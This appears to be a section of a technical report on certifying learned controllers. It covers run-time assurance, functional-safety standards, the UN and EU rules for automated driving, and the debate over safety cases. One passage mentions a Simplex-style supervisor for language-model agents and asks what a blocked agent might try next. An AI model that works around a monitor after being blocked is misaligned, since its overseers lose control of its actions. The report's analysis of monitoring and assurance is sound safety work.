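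### If the fallback is proved, why test the learned controller?

A learned controller needs testing even when its fallback, monitor and switch have been verified. Some engineers hold that these three verified components are enough to certify a controller that nobody can verify, a view that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes as one school of thought. Their argument is good because the proof covers any command, including those from a badly trained network, and still holds after the network is updated.

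A poor controller uses the fallback more often, and each use carries some risk. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, perhaps because a brake part breaks. If the learned controller needs it once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails once in 10 million hours. If the controller needs it every hour, the combination fails once in 10,000 hours. The proof is the same in both cases, so only tests of the learned controller can distinguish them. Those tests have to run the whole loop, since an intervention changes what the controller sees next. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) propose a Simplex-style supervisor for language-model agents that would have intercepted the violations they had recorded, but a recording can't show what an agent would try after the supervisor blocked it.

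The monitor's model of the plant may also be wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, but the monitor's model uses 4. The monitor begins switching to the fallback 36 metres from the obstacle, which would be enough distance if the model were right. After the half-second delay, the car has 28 metres left but needs 45 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. A learned controller that had already slowed down for the rain would have avoided the crash. When the model is wrong, safety depends on how often the learned controller brings the plant close to the limit of the safe region.

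Some hazards fall outside what the monitor checks. Before the Cruise collision, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, so a monitor that checked only for collisions on the predicted paths would not have intervened. But the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. A monitor that checks one car's distance to obstacles would not flag any of them.

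## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

A company that has tested its controller, monitor and fallback must still convince an outsider that the system is safe enough to use. In most industries the outsider works from a functional-safety standard, a set of rules for control and protection systems whose failure could hurt people.

Under these standards, engineers estimate how often each hardware part fails, because hardware wears out at random. Software fails because of mistakes people made in it, and a mistake has the same effect whenever the same conditions return, so the standards prescribe how software must be developed. Developers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, have somebody review that code and show that their tests exercised it.

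### Why learned components fit badly

In a hand-written cruise controller, a reviewer can read the few lines of code that implement the requirement to brake when the gap is too small. A neural network has no such lines, because training spreads the behaviour over all the weights. Its code only multiplies and adds, and looks the same whether the network is good or bad.

Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help much either. The two-neuron controller from the discussion of proofs computes u = −0.5 h1 + 0.5 h2. Suppose training made the second weight −0.5 instead of 0.5. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code, and a single test with a deviation of 1 metre would run every line and give the correct command, −0.5. But from a deviation of −1 metre, the car moves to −1.5 and then to −2.25, which breaks the 2-metre requirement at the second step.

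IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, covers the separate sensors, logic and valves that shut a plant down when ordinary control has failed. Fink and colleagues report that the current version does not consider neural networks for these systems. It therefore gives engineers no agreed way to show that a network is good enough, although it does not ban their use.

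Passing many tests would not be enough for a network to meet IEC 61511, because it would still lack the traceable, reviewed software that the standard expects. The standard grades shutdown systems by safety integrity level. A level 2 system must fail in fewer than one in 100 of the emergencies it is meant to stop, and a level 3 system in fewer than one in 1,000. By the rule for clean runs, 299 emergencies without a failure would support the level 2 figure with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 would support the level 3 figure.

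Plants can avoid the problem by keeping learned components out of the shutdown system. A network or an agent pipeline can then run ordinary control while conventional equipment protects the plant. This arrangement also fits the security agencies' advice of December 2025. But engineers can claim little safety benefit from the learned part, because IEC 61511 lets them credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten.

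### Standards written for learned components

Several newer documents try to say what should replace line-by-line review. Fink and colleagues name three: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems and a similar route to a requirement that a tool can check:

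1. A functional-safety engineer derives a general requirement from a risk analysis.
2. A control engineer turns it into limits on the plant, such as a temperature that must never exceed 60 °C.
3. A specialist in formal methods writes those limits as a formula or a set of equations.

The three people usually have to repeat this several times because each uses different terms. A second review by the safety engineer could have caught the faulty cruise control formula.

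ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives advice but sets no requirements. It sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. They can't fully cover the second, but engineers can identify other methods for what the standards leave out. Nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for the third class, which would probably include a language model that chose a plant's commands without a checker. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this advice into requirements.

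Road vehicles have the most complete set of standards. ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a system fault, calls for developers to test known dangerous scenarios and then show that unknown ones are rare enough. The second task is difficult because, as described earlier, a search that finds no new dangerous scenarios proves little about how rare they are. ISO/PAS 8800 adds evidence about the learned component, including the source of its data, its test results and the company's plan for monitoring it in use.

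UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard has no list of tests to pass. The developer must also choose measurements that would show if an assumption in the argument stopped being true. For example, if the safety case assumes that the radar misses fewer than one car in 10,000, the developer has to keep counting the misses.

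Aviation has moved more cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper and published a first formal proposal in November 2025. In the concept paper, the agency asks for evidence that the training data represent the operating domain and that the model works on data it has not seen. The paper covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the US and Europe, have been drafting a joint standard that begins with networks trained on labelled examples. A controller trained by trial and error, like the one on the TCV tokamak, would fall outside the standard's initial scope.

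Vehicle regulators have also been wary of components that keep learning. In a discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' international organisation supported the UN working party's view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects what the authority approved. On that view, a driving network that updated its weights every night could need a new approval after each update.

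### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN vehicle forum adopted the broadest new rules on 24 June 2026 in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined operating domain. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), this includes systems that sometimes ask a driver to take over, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. The rules would apply to this report's running example only if it also steered and no longer relied on a driver's attention. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

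The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to support that claim in four ways.

| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer provides | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for finding and controlling risks, from design to the end of the system's life | Audits the processes |
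| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements | Reviews the case and audits the choice of scenarios |
| Credible tests | Results from simulation, tracks and public roads | Judges the test environments and may run tests of its own |
| Monitoring in service | Prompt notice of critical events, regular reports and recorded driving data | Follows up the reports |

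The audit covers the company as well as the car. Under the draft guidance, for example, the authority checks that the company's safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety and contains evidence that the company is committed to it. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, stresses that no single test method is enough. A manufacturer can't rely on simulated miles alone, however many it has, and the simulator has to pass the credibility checks described earlier.

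Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the rules, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). A manufacturer therefore has to propose how many clean runs are enough and defend that number, rather than look it up.

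Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the legal notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), it will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of members at 62, so 13 would have to object. This is unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous. Guidance on interpreting the rules could follow in March 2027, so the first applications may arrive before authorities have agreed what to look for.

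The two texts differ in legal force. Countries that apply Regulation 185, such as EU members and Japan, must accept one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template, and countries such as the United States, China and Canada each decide how much of it to adopt. A country that decides not to adopt it must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

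Under mutual recognition, a weak review in one country would open many markets. At a January 2026 session, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that only receive an approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A small country that only receives approvals therefore does not need to hire simulation experts, but it relies on another country's experts for the safety of its roads.

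The US has so far taken a less strict approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027. China's representative told the UN working party that China's rules build on the global text and add more detailed provisions.

### Where a list of tests can work

The EU took a more traditional approach to cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists the test scenarios, and the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria. In return, manufacturers may sell unlimited numbers of these cars, whereas the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles otherwise caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each type.

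One test puts an object in the car's path in up to eight places, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car has to stop before reaching the object and continue once somebody removes it. Other tests send an object across the car's path or have another vehicle claim the right of way.

A list is reasonable here because the operating domain is small. The cars stay in parking areas and may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 6 metres from that speed, compared with 75 metres from motorway speed. The Commission could therefore require the car to avoid every collision with a person or object in the path ahead, which would be unrealistic on a motorway.

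The manufacturer has a lot of influence over the tests. It selects the relevant scenarios from the list, although the authority can add more. It also specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in the tests, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If a car can't detect anyone shorter than 80 centimetres, its manufacturer could propose an 80-centimetre test object. The car might then pass without anyone checking how it reacts to a crawling child, unless the authority noticed the problem and set stricter criteria.

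The EU does not rely on tests alone either, because it considers driverless systems too complex for that. Under the 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles that these rules amend (published on EUR-Lex), the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

### EU rules for machinery and AI

Factory robots and other machines come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of many machines may assess their own products, but an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", even if the manufacturer followed every relevant standard. That phrase clearly covers a light curtain or a person detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network whose weights the manufacturer froze before sale, which is the question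 that matters for most learned controllers.

The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as the utilities, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

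### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed list of tests can cover every situation on an open road, and that a developer can tune a system to pass the tests on a published list. A safety case requires the manufacturer to explain why its tests are enough for the place where the car will drive, and the manufacturer can update it when the car or the roads change.

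Critics reply that the manufacturer chooses both the argument and the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. It fears that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greater in the US than in Europe, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after they are on the road.

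Safety cases are also hard to compare. GlobalAutoRegs describes proposed guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it applies the careful-driver standard, and no approach counts as better than another. One company might show that its cars crash less often per mile than human drivers. Another might model a driver with a certain reaction time and show that its car avoids every collision the modeled driver would avoid. Both arguments could be good, but an official couldn't tell from them which car is safer.

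Leveson, who co-developed the STPA method, raised the objection about bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe, as a hazard analysis does.

The best-known example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2009), who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* that the writers of the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Both critics and defenders of safety cases can therefore cite the Nimrod, but it is stronger evidence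 against accepting a safety case without checking the work behind it.

Independent assessment is the usual safeguard against bias. The UN rules assign it to the authority, and Consumer Reports wants NHTSA either to evaluate safety claims itself or to require independent experts to do so. There is little evidence on how well this works for learned controllers. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case is a discouraging example, because its independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly. Exponent's report on the Cruise crash is a more mixed example, because the firm worked for Cruise and still published a calculation that counted against its client, though its summary was more lenient. An assessor's data may be more useful than its conclusions, which is a good reason to publish both.

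Data from service are a stronger check because the manufacturer can't choose what happens on the road. A real power cut, for example, exposed Waymo's backlog of requests. But crash counts mean little without the distance driven, so Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven under automation. For each incident, it also asks whether the car had left its operating domain, whether a system had failed and whether remote staff were involved.

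Such data can test a safety case only if the case contains a prediction that could turn out wrong. Suppose a manufacturer predicts a rate of at most one crash per million miles, and its cars crash nine times in their first 3 million. If the prediction were right, the probability of nine or more crashes would be about 0.4%, so the authority would have good grounds to reopen the approval. If the manufacturer had claimed only that the car was "acceptably safe", the authority could not have checked that claim against the crash data.

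GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments to their rules. In October 2026, the European Commission's list of items that need more work included the evidence behind safety cases and ways to test whether a case is suitable.
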